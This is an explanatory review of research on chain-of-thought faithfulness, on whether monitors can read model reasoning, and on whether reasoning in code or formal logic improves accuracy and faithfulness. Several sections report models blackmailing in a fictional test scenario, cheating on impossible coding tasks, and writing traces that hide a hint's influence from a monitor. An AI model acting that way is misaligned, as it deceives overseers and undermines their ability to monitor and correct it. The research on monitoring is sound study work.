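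A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues that such results have little to do with dishonest explanations. It imagines a machine that takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, so the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... The machine then switches off, and the person has to finish the sentence. Someone who answers "French" is telling the truth, but a perturbation test would count the answer as unfaithful, because it doesn't follow from the words before it. (The essay's author later withdrew its description of Turpin and colleagues' experiments but kept the conclusion.)

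The analogy suggests that models may ignore edits they would never have written. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested edits to reasoning traces in a fictional scenario where models often choose to blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern barely changed how often the models blackmailed, whether the sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. Rerunning the model many times from the same point and picking continuations with the intended meaning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The paper also found that a model often repeats a deleted idea later in the trace, so deleting it once can make it look unimportant. A hand edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its own reasoning.

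### What the scores pick up besides faithfulness

The simplest perturbation test removes the whole trace. Lanham and colleagues used it to compare models of different sizes, treating a model as less faithful the more often it gave the same answer with and without a trace. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, noticed that weak models often favour one answer letter. A model that always picks A will do so with or without a trace, so the test rates it as unfaithful. They corrected for this by dividing the rate of matching answers by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are reordered.

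Suppose a weak model and a strong model each give the same answer with and without a trace 90% of the time. The weak model also picks the same letter 90% of the time after the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The strong model follows the right option to its new letter and picks the same letter only 30% of the time, so its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. This example is invented, but the correction can make accurate models look less faithful in this way. In the real data, accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score and 74% in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness at all.

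The format of a trace can also mislead. In GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, the worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24." Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave such solutions to small open models after corrupting the beginning, middle or end. Corrupting the end cut Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, and corrupting the other parts did no harm. When Garcia removed only the answer line and left the reasoning alone, corrupting the end cut accuracy by just 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer rather than relying on the last reasoning steps.

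Garcia also combined good and bad reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The same model's accuracy was:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The model still needed the steps to find an answer, though it could ignore them once an answer was written. When Garcia stopped the model partway through writing its own solutions, it was right only 2% of the time after one step, compared with 56% at the end. The tendency to ignore the steps also fades in larger models. Given correct reasoning with a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never answered correctly, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so 94% of the time.

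This matters when comparing media. The English solution to John's problem ends with the number 60, but the Python program never contains that number. If an experimenter corrupted the last line of each and had the model read the corrupted versions, the English trace could look more important to the answer only because its last line contained the answer.

Ideally, researchers would check these tests on traces whose faithfulness they already know. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares the tests' results with labels for individual traces, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On logic questions, kappa ranged across models from 0.06 to 0.30 for the test that adds mistakes and from −0.15 to 0.13 for the test that cuts the trace short. This agreement is poor, but the labels are uncertain too, because whoever assigns them can't see the model's computation.

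Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) avoided this problem by constructing tasks in which the model's output can reveal which intermediate computations must have happened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that also evaluates faithfulness tests, considers this an important check but cautions that the ground truth is tied to particular tasks, so a test that does well on them may not do well on other tasks or models.

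### Can a trace be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests mistake incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A few sentences cannot describe all of a model's computation, so any such account must leave something out. They were responding to work such as *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which warns against treating traces as explanations and estimates that about a quarter of recent chain-of-thought papers do so.

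They first used three dots to replace traces that had failed the hint test. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so those traces had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint. They then sampled each model repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 tries on nearly 90% of questions, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra tries made little difference for any of the three models.

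Their best evidence comes from swapping traces. They gave a model the original question, without the hint, together with a trace that it had written when the hint was there. If x is the original question, c the original trace, c_h the trace written with the hint, and p the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the trace is the average of:

p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

With the professor hint, this effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. Macar and colleagues ran a similar test, transferring a trace one sentence at a time. As they transferred more of it, the model gradually became more likely to give the hinted answer, and usually no single sentence was responsible. Models given a hint also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests they were less inclined to question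 reasoning that led to the hinted answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

These experiments show that a trace can help cause an answer without naming everything that influenced it. They are less reassuring for an overseer, who needs to know that the professor's opinion mattered. An overseer usually sees one trace instead of sixteen, and a monitor may miss a biased argument that never mentions its bias.

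### Monitorability tests

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measures whether a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. The team built three types of evaluation, which differ in how the researchers know the right answer.

**Intervention evaluations** extend the hint test. The researchers run the model with and without some added material, such as a patient's own guess at a diagnosis, and measure how its answers change. The monitor then judges whether the material influenced the answer. The researchers tell the monitor that the material was present in both cases, so the only difference it sees between them is what the model wrote.

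**Process evaluations** use problems with few known solution methods. For one physics question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor from relativity. If the model gets a hard-to-guess answer right, it almost certainly used one of the listed methods, and the monitor looks for that method in the trace. Wrong answers are less informative because the model may have chosen a valid method and then made an arithmetic mistake.

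**Outcome-property evaluations** use behaviour that researchers can identify without reading the trace. For example, researchers give the model a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this. Labels can still be ambiguous. Some monitors flagged failed sabotage attempts, and the original scoring counted those flags as false alarms.

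To score a monitor, the researchers need to count both kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Their geometric mean, or g-mean, is:

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Guan and colleagues report the square of the g-mean, which is sensitivity times specificity. Accuracy would be misleading when models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in 5 of 100 runs, a monitor that never flags anything is 95% accurate, but its g-mean is 0. For process evaluations, the researchers have no sound way to define negative cases, so they set specificity to 1 and check separately that the monitor can reject handmade examples.

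### Counting only what the hint caused

Intervention evaluations have the same problem with guessing that METR found in hint tests. A model may give the hinted answer because of the hint, or it might have given that answer without the hint. In the second case, the monitor has no influence to detect, so penalizing it for finding none would be unfair.

Let X be 1 if the prompt contains the hint and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 otherwise. The total effect of the hint is:

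TE = E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0]

E means the average, so TE is how much more often the model gives the hinted answer when it sees the hint. Here is an example with invented numbers. An experimenter runs a model 1,000 times without a hint and 1,000 times with one. It gives the hinted answer 200 times without the hint and 600 times with it. The monitor raises the following flags:

| Invented example | Runs | Flagged |
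|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hint present, hinted answer | 600 | 300 |
| Hint present, other answer | 400 | 40 |

The total effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the hint never makes the model avoid the hinted answer, it must have caused at least 400 of the 600 hinted answers, or two-thirds. The monitor flagged half of the 600, so its uncorrected sensitivity is 0.5 and its corrected sensitivity is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75. Guan and colleagues would have given it a score of 1 if it had flagged two-thirds or more.

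Specificity is the geometric mean of the rates at which the monitor correctly left runs alone with and without the hint. Both rates are 90%, so specificity is 0.9. The squared g-mean is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and the g-mean is about 0.82. Without the correction, the squared g-mean would have been 0.45.

The correction uses the smallest number of cases that the hint could have caused, and the real number may be much higher. Guan and colleagues imagine a model that follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. The model gives the hinted answer 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it, so the total effect is 0.6 even though it follows the hint in 80% of runs. The corrected score would therefore overstate the monitor's performance. The score also depends on how many runs the monitor flags, but not on whether they are the right ones. Both problems shrink when the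 model rarely gives the hinted answer on its own, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions.

### Two cases where the measures disagreed

Li, Ma and colleagues use two case studies to show that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or the reverse. The first is their study of security holes, in which a jury of AI models graded the traces badly. Removing the internal pattern associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when random patterns were removed. This is partial evidence at best that the model's reasoning affected its answers, because the pattern was no better than the text of the trace at revealing which reasoning steps the model had written down.

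A human expert who saw the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human grades, with a kappa of 0.56. The jury's agreement with either human was only about 0.15, so the traces were probably not the jury's main obstacle.

In the second study, the prompt hinted at a wrong answer by claiming that an expert endorsed it. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had followed the hint in all 22 cases. However, the monitor was also given the correct answer, and a simple rule that used only the model's final answer did equally well, so the trace added no measurable accuracy. The researchers then tried seven ways of finding where in the model the hint took effect, mostly by copying internal activity from a run without the hint into a run with it. None found a specific place that reliably controlled the behaviour.

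About 73% of the traces in that study mentioned the expert, but the researchers could not establish whether the mention reflected how the hint had worked. The faithfulness of the traces therefore remained unknown, even though the behaviour was easy to detect. This is a weaker result than finding a monitorable trace that is definitely unfaithful, but it shows that a monitor's success can have little to do with the trace.

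### Controls for comparing two media

An experimenter comparing English prose with Python, using the same model, questions and executor for both, also needs to know how well the model does with no trace. If it can already answer from the question alone, it will still answer correctly after almost any corruption of the trace, and the test will reveal little about either medium. Where accuracy differs between the media, it helps to look separately at the questions the model gets right in both.

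In perturbation tests, either both traces should state the final answer or neither should. Removing the answer can cause problems, as when Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation and Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. The experimenter should therefore try neutral wording and check that accuracy holds before corrupting anything. The corruptions should change the same quantity in each medium, such as the 400 pages in each of John's books, and the experimenter should test the beginning, middle and end separately. Where possible, the model should write the altered step itself, because an experimenter's edit may look more out of place in one medium than in the other.

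Hint tests are harder to transfer between media. A search for the word "professor" will miss an acknowledgement written in Swahili, and a Python program has no natural place to mention a professor except in a comment. Code might therefore score badly simply because programmers don't write that way. Experimenters can instead use hints that the model has to decipher, as METR did, and look for the calculation rather than an acknowledgement. They should also measure the hint's total effect separately in each medium, because the model may follow hints more often in one of them.

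For monitorability, the same monitor should read both traces, but it may be better at interpreting one medium. With a Swahili trace, the experimenter could also give the monitor an English translation. If the monitor then performed much better, that would suggest the information was in the original but the monitor couldn't use it, provided the translator hadn't added anything. A monitor that sees only the model's actions and final answer gives the baseline for both media. The experimenter should report sensitivity and specificity separately as well as combined, because a monitor might flag more traces of every kind in an unfamiliar medium. It would then catch more misbehaviour only by raising more false alarms.

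## Code and formal notation: what they do for accuracy

In 2022, researchers began having language models write programs instead of prose and then running the programs. In *PAL* (2022), OpenAI's Codex model got 72.0% of grade-school maths problems right this way, compared with 65.6% when it reasoned in prose. The gap widened when the researchers replaced a number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits, with Codex getting 61.2% right with programs and 23.1% with prose. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported an average gain of about 12% across eight sets of maths and finance questions.

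These comparisons changed the medium and the executor together, so they couldn't show which change raised accuracy. *PAL* includes an early attempt to separate the two, in which the model wrote a program and then had to state the answer itself. It got 23.2% right, barely more than the 19.7% it got without writing any steps. But the test was unfair to code because a program such as the one for John's three books, unlike a prose solution, contains no intermediate results. A model that has to answer immediately after writing the program must do every calculation inside its layers. A fairer test would let the model work through the program line by line.

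### The three-route experiment

Tong and colleagues ran that test by giving each model every problem in three ways, which they call routes. In the prose route, the prompt forbids code, and the model reasons in words before answering. In the simulated route, the model writes a Python program and works through in text what it would do, then answers. In the executed route, a Python interpreter runs the same program, unchanged. The prose and simulated routes differ in medium, with the model as the executor in both, while the simulated and executed routes use the same code with different executors.

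The experiment covered 40 tasks whose answers a computer can check, including arithmetic with long numbers, sorting lists and finding the shortest tour of several cities. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems three times, for 20,034 comparisons. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google, Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B from Mistral, GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic.

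| Route | Medium | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | English | Model | 17.21% |
| Simulated | Python, then a worked simulation | Model | 17.37% |
| Executed | The same Python | Interpreter | 48.84% |

When the model simulated the code's execution itself, accuracy was 0.15 percentage points higher than with prose (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Running the code in an interpreter added another 31.47 points (interval +29.20 to +33.71), so the interpreter accounts for nearly all of code's advantage over prose.

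In 33.08% of cases, the interpreter produced the right answer and the model's simulation of the same program didn't. The reverse happened in 1.61% of cases, and the difference between these figures is the 31.47-point gap. When a program was correct, the model got its output wrong about two-thirds of the time. When running the program in the interpreter failed to give the right answer, 70% of the failures came from programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, and the rest came from syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

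### Prose as code plus irrelevant variation

Why did prose and simulated code do equally well? Tong and colleagues suggest that prose is like code with extra wording that doesn't affect the answer. In their mathematical model, a trace has two parts. The first, B, contains everything that determines the answer, such as the formula to apply and the starting values. The second, U, contains details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of variables. They assume that code and prose share the same B and that:

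U(prose) = U(code) + η

Here η is the additional variation in prose. One writer might say "fill the table from smaller subproblems" and another "reuse previous states" to describe the same procedure. The researchers assume that η averages zero whatever B and U(code) are, so it gives no clue to the answer. It can increase the expected error of a linear predictor that reads the trace but can't reduce it, so that error is never higher with code than with prose.

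The proof is sound, but it assumes most of its conclusion. In practice, prose can add not just wording but intermediate results, such as John's 1,200 pages, that make the answer easier to find. The theory also implies only that code is no worse than prose, so a large advantage for code would have been equally consistent with it.

To test the idea on real models, the researchers had each model translate its programs into prose, then gave it the question together with the translation. In the main comparison, models did about as well with the translations as with prose they had written from scratch. In the detailed results, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the translation. It got 39.0% right from the question alone, 52.0% with the translation and 56.5% with the original prose. On a smaller sample, where the translator had fewer examples to follow, the translation was between 5.7 and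 13.3 points behind the original prose. The original prose may have contained intermediate results that a description of a program would lack. The experiment still shows that a description of the program helps, since accuracy rose well above the question-only score.

### How far the result extends

When accuracy is only 17%, a difference between media is hard to detect. On ten of the 40 tasks, every route scored zero, including executed code. Some of those tasks involved sorting, which Python can do with one command, so the required answer format may have been part of the problem. But low scores can't fully explain why prose and simulated code performed similarly, because they also did so on simple arithmetic tasks, scoring 46.2% and 47.3%, while executed code scored 86.2%.

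The interpreter also had access to five scientific libraries. One of them, PuLP, can pass optimization problems to a ready-made solver, while a model simulating such a program would have to solve the problem itself. The gap was largest on the hard optimization tasks, at 16.8% for simulated code against 69.7% for executed code, and the libraries may account for part of it.

None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so Tong and colleagues also tested two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The pattern is the same, but the interpreter helps much less, as one would expect if the model makes fewer calculation mistakes.

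The results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't show whether code helps a stronger model, because the ranking depends on how missing responses are treated. The model scored 52.7% with prose, 73.4% with simulated code and 77.5% with executed code. But those scores cover 330 answers for prose, 158 for simulated code and only 138 for executed code, apparently because the researchers left out responses that their software couldn't read. If the missing responses count as wrong, the scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and prose ranks first.

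Another limitation is that the simulated route mixes code and prose, since the model explains in words what its program would do. The experiment therefore tests whether writing a program first improves on reasoning in prose alone, not how a model performs when it reasons only in Python.

An earlier study found much the same pattern at higher levels of accuracy. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) separates planning a solution from carrying it out. The model first writes a formal plan, which is a Python program for maths or a set of logical formulas for logic puzzles. It then answers immediately, works through the plan in text, or hands the plan to an outside tool. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

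| Method | School maths | School maths, larger numbers | Deductive logic puzzles | FOLIO logic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written steps | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Prose | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then worked steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Plan run by a tool | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

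Prose and a worked-through plan scored within two points of each other on all four sets. On maths, a plan helped little unless the model also wrote out the calculation. This fits the theoretical result that a transformer needs written tokens to do long sequences of operations, and it explains the poor result for simulated code in *PAL*.

The tool made no difference on ordinary school maths, where the model could already do the sums, but raised accuracy by about 18 points when the numbers were larger. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems partly written by experts, the tool was slightly less accurate than prose. It couldn't run 16.7% of the model's plans, so the researchers used random guesses for those answers.

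The difference in accuracy between media also depends on the model. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, got 56.2% of the school maths problems right in prose but 45.0% when it worked through its own program. On puzzles that required reasoning backwards from a conclusion, it did better with logical formulas than in prose, at 38.3% against 23.9%. An average difference close to zero, like the one Tong and colleagues found, could therefore hide differences in both directions.

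### Choosing among formal languages

If a solver does the reasoning, the formal language might seem unimportant, since the same facts can be written in many notations. But the model still has to translate the question correctly. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four languages on seven models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Here is "every cat is an animal" in three of them:

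```
First-order logic:        ∀x (Cat(x) → Animal(x))
NLTK:                     all x. (cat(x) -> animal(x))
Answer set programming:   animal(X) :- cat(X).
```

NLTK is a Python toolkit with its own syntax for first-order logic. The fourth language, Pyke, uses if-then rules that look like Python. The researchers tested all four languages with eight prompt styles on two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles. They used only first-order logic and NLTK on FOLIO, because answer set programming and Pyke can't easily express FOLIO's problems.

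A translation can fail in two ways. The solver may be unable to read it, or may read it but return a wrong answer because the model misrepresented the question. Beiser and colleagues measure the share of translations the solver can read and the share of those that produce the right answer, then multiply the two to get overall accuracy. If the shares are 80% and 75%, overall accuracy is 60%. Some errors were specific to one language. Answer set programming has two kinds of negation, and models combined them in ways the solver rejected. In Pyke, models often left out line breaks.

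Average accuracy on the two sets of generated puzzles was:

| Language | All models | Llama 8B | DeepSeek 8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 65.3% | 52.0% | 33.2% | 72.9% | 85.5% |
| NLTK | 60.4% | 54.9% | 15.8% | 72.7% | 80.3% |
| Answer set programming | 53.9% | 6.8% | 24.0% | 61.0% | 88.8% |
| Pyke | 45.8% | 20.8% | 1.4% | 59.8% | 77.3% |

The best and worst languages were almost 20 points apart on average and much further apart for some small models. The ranking also varied by model, with answer set programming last for Llama 8B and first for DeepSeek-R1.

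The cleanest comparison is between first-order logic and NLTK. They express the same logic, and one was converted into the other before both went to the same solver, so only the symbols the model wrote differed. The overall gap of five points is small relative to the uncertainty, and GPT-4o mini did equally well with both. But DeepSeek 8B was more than twice as accurate with first-order logic, so some models are evidently sensitive to notation even when the meaning and the solver stay the same.

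Some small models scored higher with formal languages than with prose. GPT-4o mini's best score was 100% with first-order logic and 84.0% with prose chain of thought. This comparison favours the formal languages, because the best score for each is the highest of 16, while the best prose score is the higher of two. The larger DeepSeek-V3 already reached 99.8% in prose, so a solver could add at most 0.2 percentage points.

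*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing prose, Python and two notations for logical constraints on 66 sets of problems. Most models did best in prose, even though outside programs ran all three formal notations and the models had chances to correct their code. The disadvantage of formal notation was greatest on difficult problems. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was the exception and did well in every notation.

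The best medium also varied with the task. GPT-4o did better with Python at sorting words and matching brackets, and better with logical formulas at judging whether an argument was valid. Prose was best for understanding jokes and for grade-school maths, where *PAL* had shown an advantage for code three years earlier. Jiang and colleagues suggest the results differ because newer models have seen far more maths worked out in prose, and because earlier researchers had tuned their methods for maths.

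### Letting the model mix prose and code

Many problems contain some steps that are easy to program and others that are not. *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counting the fruits in a list that also includes a violin. A program can add up the quantities, but Python has no built-in way to tell whether something is a fruit. In the paper's system, the interpreter runs each line it can. When it reaches a line it can't run, such as `is_fruit("violin")`, the language model supplies the result and the interpreter continues.

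This mixture was right 84% of the time on 23 difficult tasks, compared with 72% for prose. Python alone reached 48%, since it failed on almost every task that required understanding language. When the model simulated all the code, tracking the variables as it went, it reached 63%. Unlike in Tong and colleagues' experiment, simulated code was clearly worse than prose, probably because many of the tasks were a poor fit for a program.

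Current agents run code several times and use the results to decide what to do next. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how they can use variable values, test results and other execution outputs in later reasoning. The interpreter's output then becomes part of the model's input.

*Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether letting ordinary models alternate between prose and Python could replace some of the expensive training behind reasoning models. The four models tested could alternate for up to ten turns. Before the test, each model attempted five practice problems per task. The software then selected two of its solutions as examples for the prompt, giving priority to those that had helped the model solve the other practice problems. The researchers compared each model with a related reasoning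 model, such as DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek R1.

Across eight tasks, the models with code averaged 66.5%, the reasoning models 61.9%, and the ordinary models with plain chain of thought 46.6%. The models with code did better than the reasoning models on six tasks and equally well on logic puzzles. An interpreter can check a calculation but doesn't show a model which approach to try, and the models with code did much worse on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, scoring 48.8% against 71.8%.

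The gains depended on both code and the practice examples. With code but no examples, the average was only 48.3%. On a number puzzle called Countdown, DeepSeek V3 scored 22.1% with plain prose, 12.6% with code, and 71.6% with code and the examples. The examples also helped less when they were written in prose: DeepSeek V3 averaged 50.1% with those and 70.1% with examples that used code.

That comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, because the version without code also couldn't work over several turns. In one task, the model had to write a paragraph whose sentences ended with particular words. It drafted the paragraph in prose, used Python to check the endings and corrected the one it had missed. The improvement came from a reliable check followed by another attempt, and the reasoning about what to write remained in English.

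The models' use of code varied by task. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, code made up about 80% of the reasoning on logic puzzles, 20% on AIME and 10% on a word-association task. The model rarely used code for reading comprehension, so running programs can't explain much of the rise in its score there from 54.2% to 60.6%. Practice examples in prose had already raised that score to 58.1%.

### When the notation itself helps

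Comments and consistently used variable names don't affect what a program computes. If changing them affects accuracy, it must be because the model writes better or worse programs. *PAL* tests this on maths problems. The model got 71.8% right with descriptive names such as `bagel_cost`, but only 59.0% with single letters, which was lower than its score when reasoning in prose. Adding comments that explained the letters raised accuracy to 69.0%.

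In a related test, the model had to write each solution as one long expression instead of a series of named steps. Python can run either form, but accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 47.8%. The intermediate lines apparently helped the model work out what to calculate, even though the interpreter did the calculation.

The same principle applies to logic. *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025) recommends writing "if it rains, the street is wet" as `Rains → WetStreet` instead of `p1 → p2`. The two formulas are logically equivalent, but the first keeps words that the model can connect to the question. Part of a notation's value to a model may therefore come from the ordinary words in it.

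A model's familiarity with a notation also affects its score. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples in one of their constraint notations, which raised its score in that notation by 28.1 points but lowered its score in Python by 15.8 points. Training on Python improved scores in the other notations as well, possibly because the model had already seen so much code. A poor score in an unusual notation may mean only that the model has had little practice with it.

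Outside execution helps for a different reason, by removing the model's calculation errors. In Tong and colleagues' analysis, an interpreter improves accuracy if the model more often writes a correct program and then miscalculates its result than writes a faulty program and still finds the right answer. The interpreter therefore tends to help with long calculations and large numbers, while working in text tends to be better for questions that are hard to formalize, because the model still has the original question and can sometimes recover from a bad translation. As models get better at arithmetic, they gain less from an interpreter on easy problems, though they may also write correct programs for harder problems that would be impractical to work through in text.

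## Code and formal notation: whether the written steps decide the answer

Running a model's code can make its answers more accurate, but the strongest argument for having models reason in code is about faithfulness. If a deterministic program computes the answer from the trace, the trace must have produced that answer, whereas an answer written after prose reasoning may not have come from the prose. This argument covers only the step from trace to answer.

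### The argument from execution

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to make the argument in full. It begins with a model's prose solution to a problem about a boy selling his toys. The model added up his money, reached $200 and then wrote "The answer is 0", which doesn't follow from anything before it.

Faithful CoT is a method with two stages. First, a language model translates the question into a program with English comments. Then a deterministic solver runs the program and returns the answer. The method uses Python for maths, a logic language called Datalog for some factual questions, and a planning language for household robot tasks.

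In ordinary chain of thought, the probability of the answer is p(y | x, c), so the answer y can depend directly on the question x as well as on the chain c. If a solver runs a program z, that becomes:

p(y | x, z) = 1 if running z gives y, and 0 otherwise

The question has no influence on the right-hand side. It can affect the answer only by affecting which program the model writes.

With OpenAI's Codex model, Faithful CoT was more accurate than reasoning in prose on nine of ten sets of problems. In the preprint, it scored 72.1% against 63.1% on grade-school maths and 58.9% against 40.8% on working out family relationships. It did worse on StrategyQA (63.0% against 73.2%), whose questions depend mostly on recalling the right facts. Lyu and colleagues took the results as evidence that a faithful method need not be less accurate. However, the later three-route experiment suggests that such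 gains come mainly from the interpreter.

### What the solver can't explain

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is "still opaque", since running a program doesn't reveal why the model wrote it.

One of the paper's examples shows how much this can leave out. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. The Datalog program compares the two numbers and answers no. The comparison is trivial, and the only difficult step was recalling the densities. If the model had been inclined to answer yes, it could have written 1.2 for the pear, and the solver would have derived yes just as reliably. Models do adjust facts this way in prose, as in the earlier example where a model changed its estimate of a novel's length to suit its answer, and Datalog would not prevent it.

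The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, because the solver ignores them. Lyu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers on grade-school maths. In 24 of them, the English comment stated the right question but the code beneath it did not correctly compute the answer. Someone who read only the comments would have found nothing wrong. The comments can still help the model, as removing them clearly lowered accuracy on the family relationships task but made little difference on three others.

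### Testing code with a suggested wrong answer

If code prevents unfaithful reasoning, a misleading hint should do less harm when the model has to write a program. An early study, posted on an internet forum, tested this directly by giving GPT-4o 500 multiple-choice maths questions, with and without a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model solved the questions either in prose or by writing and running Python.

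The suggestion lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 83% in prose and from 95.8% to 90.7% in Python. Python made the model more accurate, but the drop was about five percentage points in both. The error rate rose proportionally more in Python, where it more than doubled.

The paper describes two ways in which the Python answers went wrong. In the more common one, the model wrote correct code and then misread the result. One question asked for the chance that four students chosen at random from a class of 28 would include at least two of the top three in geography. The program correctly returned about 0.0452 (37/819), but the model then stated that this equaled 51/3448, the option the user had suggested. That fraction is about 0.015, about a third of the program's result.

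In the other, rarer failure, the code solved a different problem. In one question about red and blue lava lamps, the model had to find the probability that two dependent events would both happen. Its program treated them as independent and returned 0.5, which matched the suggested answer of 1/2, but the right answer was 7/20. This could have been an ordinary mistake that coincidentally matched the suggestion, since the model also got 4.2% of the questions wrong in Python without a suggested answer.

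The geography answer reveals a gap in the argument from execution. The interpreter determined the number 0.0452, but the model still had to choose an option, and it could see the user's suggestion again when it did. If a is the answer the user receives, its probability is p(a | x, z, y), which again depends on the question. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, call this step of reporting a solver's result in ordinary language "essentially unstudied". A system could avoid the problem by showing users the program's output directly, which is easy for a number but harder when the output needs interpreting.

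The study compares prose with Python for only one model and one kind of question. It describes one case in which the code itself produced the suggested answer, but doesn't report how often the model misread correct results. Apparently no one has published a replication on newer models that compares prose with executed Python under the same hints. Later researchers have instead studied whether models follow the formal steps they write.

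### Whether models follow their own formal steps

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran a perturbation test on structured traces. They chose four tasks in which the trace fully determines the right answer, so an edit to the trace has exactly one correct consequence. The tasks were grading chemistry answers with a checklist, checking claims with a list of yes-or-no questions, checking statements against a table with a formal query, and predicting the output of a Python function by listing its variables line by line.

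In an example of the Python task, the model sees this function and has to work out f(3):

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The model writes in its trace that y is 4, then answers 8. The experimenter changes y to 7 in the trace and asks for the answer again. A model that relies on the trace should now answer 14, while one that goes back to the function will still answer 8.

Across twelve models, the answers usually matched the traces before the edit but did so much less often afterwards. On three of the four tasks, the share of answers that matched the trace both before and after the edit was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share that matched before it. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest drop on the Python task, where its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited trace only 17% of the time. Somov and colleagues suggest that models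 good at code can work out the answer from the function without the trace. On the chemistry task, where the model has to add up the checklist to get a grade, the strongest models followed edits more reliably.

Some of this has a more innocent explanation. A model that answers 8 may have noticed that the edited trace contradicts the function and ignored the mistake, which is what most users would want. Somov and colleagues tested this by telling models that the trace might have been altered and that they should trust it over everything else. For Qwen3 8B, the instruction helped on the chemistry task, made no difference on the Python task and hurt on the fact-checking task.

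Models generally followed corrections to traces they had got wrong less often than they followed edits that introduced an error. A teacher who fixes a mistake in a model's checklist may therefore not see the grade change. However, the corrections were tested on questions the model had already failed, and those questions may have been harder.

The gap nearly disappeared when an outside tool computed the answer and the model only had to copy the edited trace into a request to the tool. The remaining gap was below three points in most combinations of model and task. Very small models were an exception on the chemistry task, where they often failed to write a usable request. This result supports the argument from execution. The earlier reservation still applies, because the researchers counted the tool's output as the model's answer and didn't test whether the model would report it correctly.

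Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write their reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. John's three books would look roughly like this:

```
[{"id": "books",  "type": "const", "value": 3},
 {"id": "length", "type": "const", "value": 400},
 {"id": "rate",   "type": "const", "value": 20},
 {"id": "pages",  "type": "op", "op": "*", "inputs": ["books", "length"]},
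 {"id": "days",   "type": "op", "op": "/", "inputs": ["pages", "rate"]}]
```

Each line of a graph is either a number from the question or an operation on earlier lines, and the last line gives the answer. The trained models averaged 59% on a set of computer-generated maths problems, the best result of any method tested. On competition maths they averaged only 19%, compared with 61% for models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to reason in free text.

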